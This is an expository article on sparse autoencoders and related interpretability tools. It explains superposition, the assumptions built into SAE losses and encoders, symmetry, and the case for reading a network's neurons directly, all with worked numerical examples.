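# Symmetry-aware sparse autoencoders and other structured tools for interpreting neural networks

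## Background: activations, sparse autoencoders and symmetry

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to make that activity readable. It rewrites each snapshot of activity as a short sum of directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. The standard SAE treats a concept as a single fixed direction. Symmetry-aware SAEs relax this assumption for concepts that change in an orderly way when someone rotates or shifts the input. Other structured variants represent concepts that fill a plane, sit in a hierarchy or unfold over time.

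### Activations and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron. Here, *activation* means the whole list, which is the network's vector at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The activations of a layer with d neurons lie in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space.

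Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They look instead for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a weekday". A feature need not match any single neuron.

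Features are hard to define exactly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, so it excludes anything a network has discovered that we have not. They loosely settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

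### Superposition

A single neuron can respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests. Elhage and colleagues explored *superposition* as an explanation, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are not quite perpendicular.

A picture from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows how this can work. Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to hold the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, pointing to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock:

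red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.866), blue = (−0.5, −0.866).

The network stores a colour as the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. This reduces three numbers to two, so some different colours must be stored at the same point. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) are both stored at (1/3, 0), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel out.

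The collisions disappear if no colour uses more than two of the three arrows. The arrows cut the plane into three wedges, and within a wedge only one pair of amounts leads to any given point. Sparsity matters so much in the subject because a point in the plane can determine three amounts if at least one of them is zero, but not if all three are arbitrary.

Getting the amounts back out is a separate problem. The simplest readout takes the dot product of the activation with each arrow. For pure red at strength 1 this gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if we replace negative numbers by zero, an operation known as ReLU, the answer is exactly right. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this works for a single active feature at any strength. With red and green both at strength 1, however, the activation is (0.5, 0.866) and the dot products are 0.5,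 0.5 and −1. The readout finds the right two colours at half their true strength. In general, if dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ its strength, the readout along dᵢ returns

zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over all j other than i.

The sum is the *interference* from other features. It is small when few of them are present at once, or when their directions are close to perpendicular to dᵢ. Two dimensions have little room for nearly perpendicular directions, but Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, that the number of directions that fit with all pairwise overlaps below a fixed small bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

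Elhage and colleagues observed superposition when they trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two neighbouring features in the pentagon both have strength 1, the readout for each is 1.31 instead of 1. These were toy networks with made-up inputs, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much the results carry over to real networks.

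### The linear representation hypothesis

The colour picture generalises to a formula for an activation x:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with only a few of the zᵢ different from zero.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, each zᵢ is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that feature is present, and n may be far larger than the number of neurons. This is the *linear representation hypothesis* in the form that matters for SAEs. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Whether a text is in French can therefore be a complicated function of its letters, as long as the network records the answer by adding a multiple of one direction. Definitions of the hypothesis vary (Shi and colleagues, for instance, leave out sparsity), and anyone testing it must first separate the several meanings of "linear".

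### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use an SAE to try to run this formula backwards. They start with a large collection of activations and must estimate the unknown directions and strengths together. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries whose entries could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of natural images. As Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, SAEs follow the same template, with a network's activations in place of the image patches.

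*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out what became the usual routine: sample activations from a language model, train an SAE on them, and take the dictionary from its weights. Nobody has to label anything in advance. The SAE itself has two halves. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers z, the *latents*:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b).

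Here E is a matrix, and b and c are constant vectors. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = Dz + c.

Each column of the matrix D is a learned direction, called an *atom*, and together the atoms make up the *dictionary*. A dictionary normally has many more atoms than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

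Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible. In the original recipe the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term is the *L1 penalty*, which charges for every unit of latent used, at a rate λ that the researcher picks. Without it there would be nothing to choose between rival explanations of the same activation. The point (1/3, 0) is dark red or salmon, and both rebuild it perfectly, but dark red costs λ/3 in penalty while salmon costs seven times as much. (For the charge to mean anything the atoms need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the atoms to match.)

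Training with an L1 penalty pulls latents below their true values. Suppose the dictionary consists of the three colour arrows, each row of E equals the matching atom, and b and c are zero. For pure red, x = (1, 0), the encoder computes (1, −0.5, −0.5), the ReLU leaves (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1. Reducing the red latent by 5%, to 0.95, adds a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.095, so the total loss falls to 0.0975.

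Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with a rule called *TopK*. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets all others to zero,

z = TopK(E(x − c)),

and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With k = 1, pure red keeps its latent of 1 and the loss is zero. TopK also lets the researcher fix the number of active latents directly, where the older recipe needs trial and error with λ. In their comparisons it gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and they used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

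Neither recipe reconstructs the mixed colour correctly. When red and green are both present, the input to the same small SAE is x = (0.5, 0.866). The latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433), and the squared error is 0.25. No other choice of E would fix this for every mixture of two colours. To read red correctly in the presence of either green or blue, the row of E for red would have to be perpendicular to both of those arrows. Since the three arrows sum to zero, that row would also be perpendicular to red, so it could not detect red. Slower methods that search for the best latents separately for each activation would get the colours right. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features that the network itself cannot read from the activations.

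The researcher chooses the number of atoms, which affects which latents the autoencoder learns. *Feature splitting* occurs when several more narrowly tuned latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one.

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A square photograph can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Doing any two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the four, and each can be undone by one of them. A set of transformations with these properties is called a *group*. The *orbit* of the photograph is the set of pictures these rotations produce, usually four different ones. A plain plus sign has an orbit of one picture because it looks the same after every rotation.

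A function f that reports whether the photograph contains a bicycle is *invariant*, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every picture x and every turn g, because the answer does not depend on which way up the photograph is. If f instead reports the direction in which an arrow in the photograph points, turning the picture turns the answer by the same amount, so f(gx) = g f(x) and f is *equivariant*. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) use these standard definitions in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* and stress that scientific images, such as those of cells and galaxies, have many symmetries of this kind.

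To connect this with activations, we write a turn as an operation on vectors. When the arrow is at angle θ, its direction is the vector (cos θ, sin θ). A quarter-turn anticlockwise multiplies this vector by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Four multiplications bring the vector back to where it started, just as four quarter-turns restore the photograph. The matrix for a turn by any angle α has rows (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α), and multiplying the matrix for 30 degrees by the one for 60 gives the one for 90. A *representation* of a group assigns each transformation g a matrix, usually written ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices for two transformations gives the matrix for their combination.

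A representation that can't be broken up into smaller ones is called *irreducible*. The rotations of a circle, acting on the plane as above, are an example, because no line through the centre stays in place under every rotation. The circle has other irreducible representations. The pair (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) goes round twice as θ goes round once, so a rotation by α turns it by 2α. The pair (cos 3θ, sin 3θ) turns by 3α, and so on, while a constant doesn't change. Any reasonable function of θ is a sum of these waves and a constant, called its Fourier series. A function on evenly spaced points, such as the seven weekdays on a dial, is a sum of the same waves sampled at those points. These waves also appear in trained networks. Levine cites a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that learned to add whole numbers on a dial of p positions and had these waves in its weights.

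### When the assumed structure is wrong

Suppose that rotating the input multiplies the activation by a matrix ρ(g). Erdogan and Lucic apply that matrix to the sparse sum, term by term:

ρ(g)x ≈ z₁ρ(g)d₁ + z₂ρ(g)d₂ + … + zₙρ(g)dₙ.

The directions rotate, but the strengths stay the same. An ordinary SAE has only fixed atoms, so it may need a separate atom for each orientation of the same feature, up to four for quarter-turns. Its output doesn't show that these atoms are versions of the same feature.

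Concepts stored as circles cause a different problem. For example, a network might store hue as a position on a circle in a plane, with every hue equally common. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on that circle with at most two non-zero latents. Because the hues are equally common, rotating the three atoms together by any angle gives equally good reconstruction and sparsity. None of these atoms is a concept, because the concept is the whole circle. Whether trained networks store concepts this way has to be tested by experiment, but an SAE would return a list of atoms in either case. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE can still produce a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions.

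Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues, whose results did much to popularise the method, said they were agnostic on much the same question. The answer presumably depends on how well the tool fits the network, which raises the question of what happens when the tool assumes a structure that the network doesn't have.

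## Stating what a sparse autoencoder assumes

To find out whether an SAE suits a network, a researcher first needs to list the SAE's assumptions. Some are implicit in the word "linear", and the rest come from the loss and the form of the encoder.

### Four meanings of "linear"

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims and not a single one. The claims differ in what kind of mathematical object a feature is. To tell the objects apart, change the coordinates of activation space and ask how each object must change in order to keep describing the same thing. Take the change

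x′ = Ax + t,

where A is an invertible matrix, which may rotate, stretch or shear the space, and t is a fixed shift.

In the oldest interpretation, a feature is a *displacement*, the difference v = x₂ − x₁ between two activations. Early work on word vectors used "linear" in this sense, having found that word pairs with the same relationship differ by roughly the same offset. Under the map x′ = Ax + t, the shift t cancels, so v′ = Av.

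A feature can also be a *readout*, a list of weights w used to recover a property from the activation x by computing w · x + b. The result stays the same in the new coordinates only if w′ = A⁻ᵀw and b′ = b − w′ · t, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A.

SAEs rely on a third meaning of "feature", which is one term zᵢdᵢ in the sum x = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ. When x becomes Ax + t, the constant c becomes Ac + t and each direction dᵢ becomes Adᵢ, but the strengths zᵢ do not change.

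Finally, a feature can be a *subspace* U, such as the plane that contains a circle of weekdays. Applying A turns U into AU, the set of all vectors Au with u in U, which has the same dimension. A feature can therefore be linear in this sense without being a single direction.

None of these claims involves an angle or a length, but the usual evidence for them does, because cosines need angles and the size of an intervention needs a scale. Yao and colleagues conclude that the geometry comes from the evidence, not the hypothesis.

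### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A steering vector is a displacement that researchers add to activations to change a model's output. A linear probe is a readout, a simple classifier trained on activations. Both are lists of d numbers, and people often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with an average activation of (3, 2) on French text and (2, 1) on English text. The steering vector from English to French is v = (1, 1). A probe with the same vector as its weights, w = (1, 1), and bias b = −4 returns 1 for the French average and −1 for the English one.

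We now double the first neuron's output, add 5 to it, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo both, so the network still computes the same function. The averages move to (11, 2) and (9, 1), so the steering vector is now (2, 1). The probe that gives the same answers as before has w′ = (0.5, 1) and b′ = −6.5. The cosine between the steering vector and the probe has dropped from 1 to 0.8, even though the network handles French and English as it did before.

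Because of this difference, steering with probe weights affects the two networks differently, even though they compute the same function. In the original network, adding w to the English average gives (3, 2), which is the French average. In the rescaled network, adding w′ gives (9.5, 2), and the probe's score at this point is 0.25 instead of 1.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible A, except the rule that sends every probe to zero. The conversion works if A can only be a rotation or reflection, because then A⁻ᵀ = A. If uniform scaling is also allowed, the directions still agree but the lengths do not, because doubling all activations doubles v and halves w. One fix is to keep only the probe's direction and take the length from the data. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023) does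 this by scaling the added vector by the standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction.

### Group, object, procedure and predicate

Yao and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should state four things:

- the group G of transformations that count as mere changes of description;
- the kind of object M the claim is about, and how G acts on it;
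- the procedure F that produces the object from activations;
- the predicate P, which is what the claim finally asserts about the object.

One example is the claim that a layer represents "French" and "formal" in perpendicular directions. The object is the pair of directions, the procedure for finding them might be to subtract average activations, and the predicate is that the cosine of the angle between them is zero. The largest suitable group of transformations consists of rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scalings, because stretching space unevenly can change the cosine.

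Such a claim is sound if it meets two conditions. First, the procedure must be equivariant and the predicate invariant under G, so that the verdict does not depend on the coordinates. Second, G must contain every transformation that the architecture permits and that leaves the model's function unchanged. One can always meet the first condition by shrinking G, so Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds. The second condition limits how far G can be shrunk.

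In a transformer's attention head, each token has a *query* vector q and a *key* vector k, and the dot product q · k determines how much one token draws on another. Because only the dot product matters, we can multiply every key by an invertible matrix and every query by that matrix's inverse transpose without changing the model's output. This can change the cosine similarity between keys. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by ten and divide the first coordinate of every query by ten, the keys become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98. The computation is the same in both cases, so we can't learn anything about it from the cosine similarity between keys.

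Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on a token's position. This leaves less freedom, but each pair can still be rescaled on its own, which can change cosines in a head with more than one pair. KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys that resemble each other, measures resemblance by cosine. Yao and colleagues argue that the geometry used to explain KeyDiff is not a property of the model's function, though they do not dispute that the method works. They suggest averaging (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the model's queries instead. This average is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in all equivalent versions of the model.

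Yao and colleagues accept that training returns one particular set of weights, and that the angles between its keys are a fact about those weights. But they conclude that anyone who reports such an angle as more than a fact about one training run has to show that it recurs across runs. The same exchange between queries and keys does not change the residual stream (the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to), so it is not an objection to an SAE trained there.

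### What the loss leaves free

An SAE has symmetries of its own, and they are narrower than those of the sum it tries to recover. Apply x′ = Ax + t to every activation, multiply the atoms by A, and let the encoder undo A and t. The latents come out exactly as before. The reconstruction error, however, changes from r = x − x̂ to Ar, and its squared length is

‖Ar‖² = rᵀAᵀAr.

The squared error ‖Ar‖² equals ‖r‖² for every possible error r only if AᵀA is the identity, which means that A is a rotation or a reflection. For any other A, the old solution is still available, but training minimises a different quantity and may lead to another dictionary.

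Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, measured how much this matters. If one direction is stretched by 100 and another is left alone, errors that were equal before the stretch contribute to the squared error in a ratio of 10,000 to 1 after it. They built artificial activations in eight dimensions by adding two of 16 known directions at a time, trained TopK SAEs on them, and scored recovery by the average cosine between the learned atoms and the true directions. Recovery was 0.913 without stretching, 0.744 when the largest stretch was 10 times the smallest, and 0.506 when it was 100 times the smallest. Undoing the stretch before training brought recovery back to 0.913.

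Undoing such a stretch does not always improve recovery. In another of their experiments, the known directions had unit length in the stretched coordinates. Training in those coordinates gave a recovery of 0.836, and undoing the stretch lowered it to 0.482. Recovery was always best in the coordinates where the features had been generated, and in a real network nobody knows which those are.

The effect in real models also looks smaller. Xiao and Wilson compared two coordinate systems, before and after the final linear map from activations to output scores, in three small language models whose stretch ratios ranged from 14 to 79. SAEs were almost always better at reconstructing what their own loss measured. Those trained before the map reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 settings, by 0.005 to 0.097 of explained variance, and those trained after it reconstructed the output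 scores better in 17. Even rotations are harmless only in theory, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately and can reach a different solution after a rotation.

The latents have a separate freedom, because replacing the dictionary D with DB and the latents z with B⁻¹z, for any invertible matrix B, leaves the reconstruction Dz unchanged. Without a sparsity penalty, the atoms would therefore be arbitrary mixtures. Suppose an activation equals the atom d₁, giving an L1 penalty of 1. If the mixtures (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 replace d₁ and a perpendicular atom d₂, the same activation needs both new atoms at 0.71 each, and the L1 penalty rises to 1.41. Yao and colleagues note that only relabelling the latents and flipping their signs leaves such a penalty unchanged for every possible latent vector. In an SAE with a ReLU, sign flips are also ruled out because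 latents cannot be negative.

That settles which mixings leave the penalty unchanged for all data, but a particular dataset can add ties, as the circle of hues did. The penalty may also favor directions that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network stores "base64 text" (a way of writing data as letters and digits) along d₁ and adds a perpendicular d₂ when the characters are digits. The activation for digits is then d₁ + d₂. Reconstructing it with two atoms, one along each direction, gives a penalty of 2, while using one atom along the sum gives 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when some other feature is active. Such a dictionary therefore can't keep both a general feature and a special case of it unchanged. This means feature splitting is not evidence that a network lacks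 hierarchies, because the objective would break them up anyway. The proof concerns an ideal dictionary learner without an encoder. In real SAEs, Dorrell found that the optimality conditions held on the training data but failed increasingly as the data became less similar to it.

### The shapes an encoder can detect

The encoder adds restrictions that are not in the loss. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes them using the *receptive field* of a latent, the set of activations for which the latent is above zero. For a latent to represent one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's activations and no others. The encoder limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, so it builds in an assumption about the shapes of concepts.

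In a ReLU encoder, latent i is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU is a variant that sets a latent to zero until its input passes a learned threshold, then lets the full value through. Its receptive fields have the same shape. Both encoders assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest.

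TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, and the boundary where two latents score equally passes through the centre c of the activations. Each latent's receptive field is a union of pyramids with their tips at c, so whether a latent is active depends on the activation's direction from c and not its distance. Fixing k also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents, but a concept that spreads over 60 dimensions needs far more than one that spreads over six.

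Hindupur and colleagues derive all of this from one description. Each encoder applies a linear map, then replaces the result with the nearest point in a fixed set (JumpReLU combines two such steps). For ReLU, the set contains all vectors with no negative entries. For TopK, it contains only the vectors that also have at most k non-zero entries. Choosing an encoder means choosing this set, and therefore the receptive fields.

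*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limits for ReLU. Its conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. One latent can separate a concept only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of everything else. Separating it with several latents that must all be active together only requires that its hull contain no other concept's points. The restriction that Hindupur and colleagues describe is therefore tightest when researchers read latents one at a time, as most do.

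### Two tests on artificial data

To test the claim about boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three. They then trained SAEs with 128 latents and scored the best latents for each cluster by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activity that falls on the right cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster it catches) and equals 1 only when both are perfect.

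ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on the outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. A half-plane that faces an inner cluster head-on scores 0.5 because it also includes the two outer clusters beside it, giving a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. A tilted line could exclude one of them and reach about 0.67, so training also seems to have missed the best available solution. All the SAEs had similar reconstruction error, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

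TopK did only moderately well on both clusters, even though they are well separated by angle. The test may have put TopK at a disadvantage, because the smallest k was 4 in a two-dimensional space, where two atoms at right angles can already reconstruct much of the data. Hindupur and colleagues report that TopK did learn a redundant solution of this sort.

The other test varied dimension, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space that had the same total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and stayed below 20% for nearly all of them. Neither kind of encoder passed both tests.

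### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues then built an encoder to pass both. They call it SpaDE, for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. It stores a list of *prototypes* w₁, …, wₙ, which are points in activation space, and computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₙ‖²).

Sparsemax moves a list of numbers to the nearest list that has no negative entries and sums to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. If an activation's squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and λ = 1, the latents are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With λ = 5, they are 1, 0 and 0. Training adjusts λ, and the number of active latents can vary between activations. The loss also penalizes each latent in proportion to the squared distance between its prototype and the activation, which pulls prototypes towards the data.

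Changing the encoder also changes what a concept is. In an ordinary SAE, atoms are directions, and reconstructions fill an unbounded cone. When the latents sum to 1, atoms are points, and every reconstruction lies inside their convex hull. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) sets out this distinction.

SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In the other test, at one setting, the number of active latents almost exactly matched each cluster's dimension. SpaDE's designers chose these tests to expose the faults they were repairing, so results on trained networks are stronger evidence. On a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1, ahead of ReLU and JumpReLU. Hindupur and colleagues tuned the rival SAEs for this comparison but kept SpaDE's sparsity setting from the cluster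 tests. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best latents perfectly matched a few of ten image classes, including a fish and a breed of dog.

All these tests used concepts that exclude each other. For example, a token is either a noun or a verb, and a photograph shows either a fish or a petrol pump. SpaDE's advantage is untested for features that occur together, which are the ones superposition concerns. SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie apart in Euclidean distance, and a large λ can split one concept into several, as happened to one of the six clusters. A ReLU encoder can compensate for any stretching of activation space by changing its weights. Stretching changes the distances SpaDE uses, however, so both its encoder and its loss depend on the choice of coordinates.

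Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), two of whom had helped to design SpaDE, got a different result in a later comparison, *From States to Dynamics*. They trained or borrowed eight types of SAE for OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and tried to detect illegal moves from how far the latents jump between one move and the next. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Raw activations gave about 0.68. The best SAE, with about 0.75, was the Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. The comparison was not quite even, because five of the SAEs came from other researchers and had been trained on activations scaled differently. Still, the result fits the earlier conclusion of Hindupur and colleagues that no single architecture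 is best for every purpose.

### Assumptions and how they fail

| Assumption | What would violate it | What the failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A probe and a steering vector are the same kind of object | Activation space has no natural scale for each direction | Steering with probe weights has different effects in networks that compute the same function |
| Angles between activations are meaningful | Activations are queries or keys | Cosines change while the model's output does not |
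| Errors in all directions matter equally (squared-error loss) | Some directions are stretched far more than others, relative to the features | Atoms drift from the true features: recovery falls from 0.913 to 0.506 |
| No feature depends on another being active (L1 penalty) | One concept is a special case of another | The general atom splits into narrower ones |
| Each concept is a fixed direction | A concept lies on a circle or a curved surface | Many atoms each cover a piece of it |
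| A flat boundary separates each concept (ReLU, JumpReLU) | Other concepts surround it | One latent also responds to the neighbours: F1 of 0.5 or less |
| Concepts differ in direction from the centre (TopK) | Two concepts lie in the same direction at different distances | The same latents respond to both |
| Every concept needs equally many latents (TopK) | Concepts differ in dimension | High error on concepts with more than k dimensions |
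| Distance separates concepts (SpaDE) | Concepts overlap or lie close together | Latents for different concepts are active together |

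## Deciding whether to use the network's own neurons instead

A researcher who interprets neurons directly doesn't have to train a dictionary, and no sparsity penalty biases the result. This is worth trying only where the neuron axes matter to the network's computation and a person can understand what each one represents.

### Which layers have natural axes

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. Its neurons are the entries of the longer vector after σ is applied.

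Because σ acts on one entry at a time, it ties the computation to particular axes, and researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and σ is ReLU, so the output is (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the neighbouring matrices can't compensate for the rotation. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that they can compensate for a reordering of the neurons, for any function applied entry by entry.

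Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a gated version of the MLP, in which a neuron outputs σ(g)u, where g and u are two different readouts of the residual stream. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and the output is roughly

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the first square dominates and strongly negative when the second does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the input directions for these two cases are nearly perpendicular. They therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, which other researchers call its poles.

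The residual stream has no privileged basis, because we can rotate its coordinates without changing the model's answers. For any rotation Q, we replace the stream's vector x with Qx throughout the model. A matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, so it still computes WQᵀQx = Wx, and a matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same Q must apply to the token embeddings, every layer and the output head. An MLP's output has no privileged basis either, because the model adds it to the stream.

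Normalisation complicates this, because a model rescales the stream's vector before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), and rotation doesn't change that length. *QuaRot* (2024) gives the identity RMSNorm(X) = RMSNorm(XQᵀ)Q, which holds once any per-coordinate scale factors have been moved into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the vector's component along the direction where all entries are equal. Subtracting the average turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if we first rotate (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), the result is (−0.71, 0.71). In a numerical test with random rotations, *KroQuant* (2026) found a largest deviation of 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

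*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) removes the LayerNorm exception by rewriting LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, a scaling and an offset. The neighbouring layers can absorb the centring, scaling and offset, which restores the symmetry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that SliceGPT, a method for shrinking models, depends on this rewriting.

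In theory no coordinate of the residual stream should matter more than another, but Caples and Neuhaus describe coordinates whose scales differ widely in practice. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had earlier ruled out several other causes and suspected the Adam optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports that suspicion by showing that the outsized coordinates effectively disappear when Adam keeps its running averages of the gradients in rotated coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the effect of rotation on a fitted matrix. The rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left plain gradient descent's solution unchanged up to rounding, but it did not make recovery systematically better or worse. Outsized coordinates are an effect of the optimiser, and they give no reason to expect each axis of the stream to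 represent one concept.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed how much the choice of axes matters. They looked for the *circuit* behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning the small set of units that makes the model continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked whether the preference for the right verb remained. They also did this to the units inside the circuit, which should remove the preference.

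Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates as the "neuron" baseline, which made SAEs look better than they should have. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and the neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

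They also traced 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but weaker evidence about typical neurons, since 234 of the 257 were left out.

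### The case that most neurons are readable

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread these examples and that superposition was the wrong explanation for them.

The main evidence from language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, many with minor offshoots on related themes, while about 7% do two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. The offshoots often make sense once one knows how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

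The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When the architecture was changed but the model size and training data stayed the same, Cammarata judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. This shows that ordinary design faults can make neurons look incoherent, at least in one vision model.

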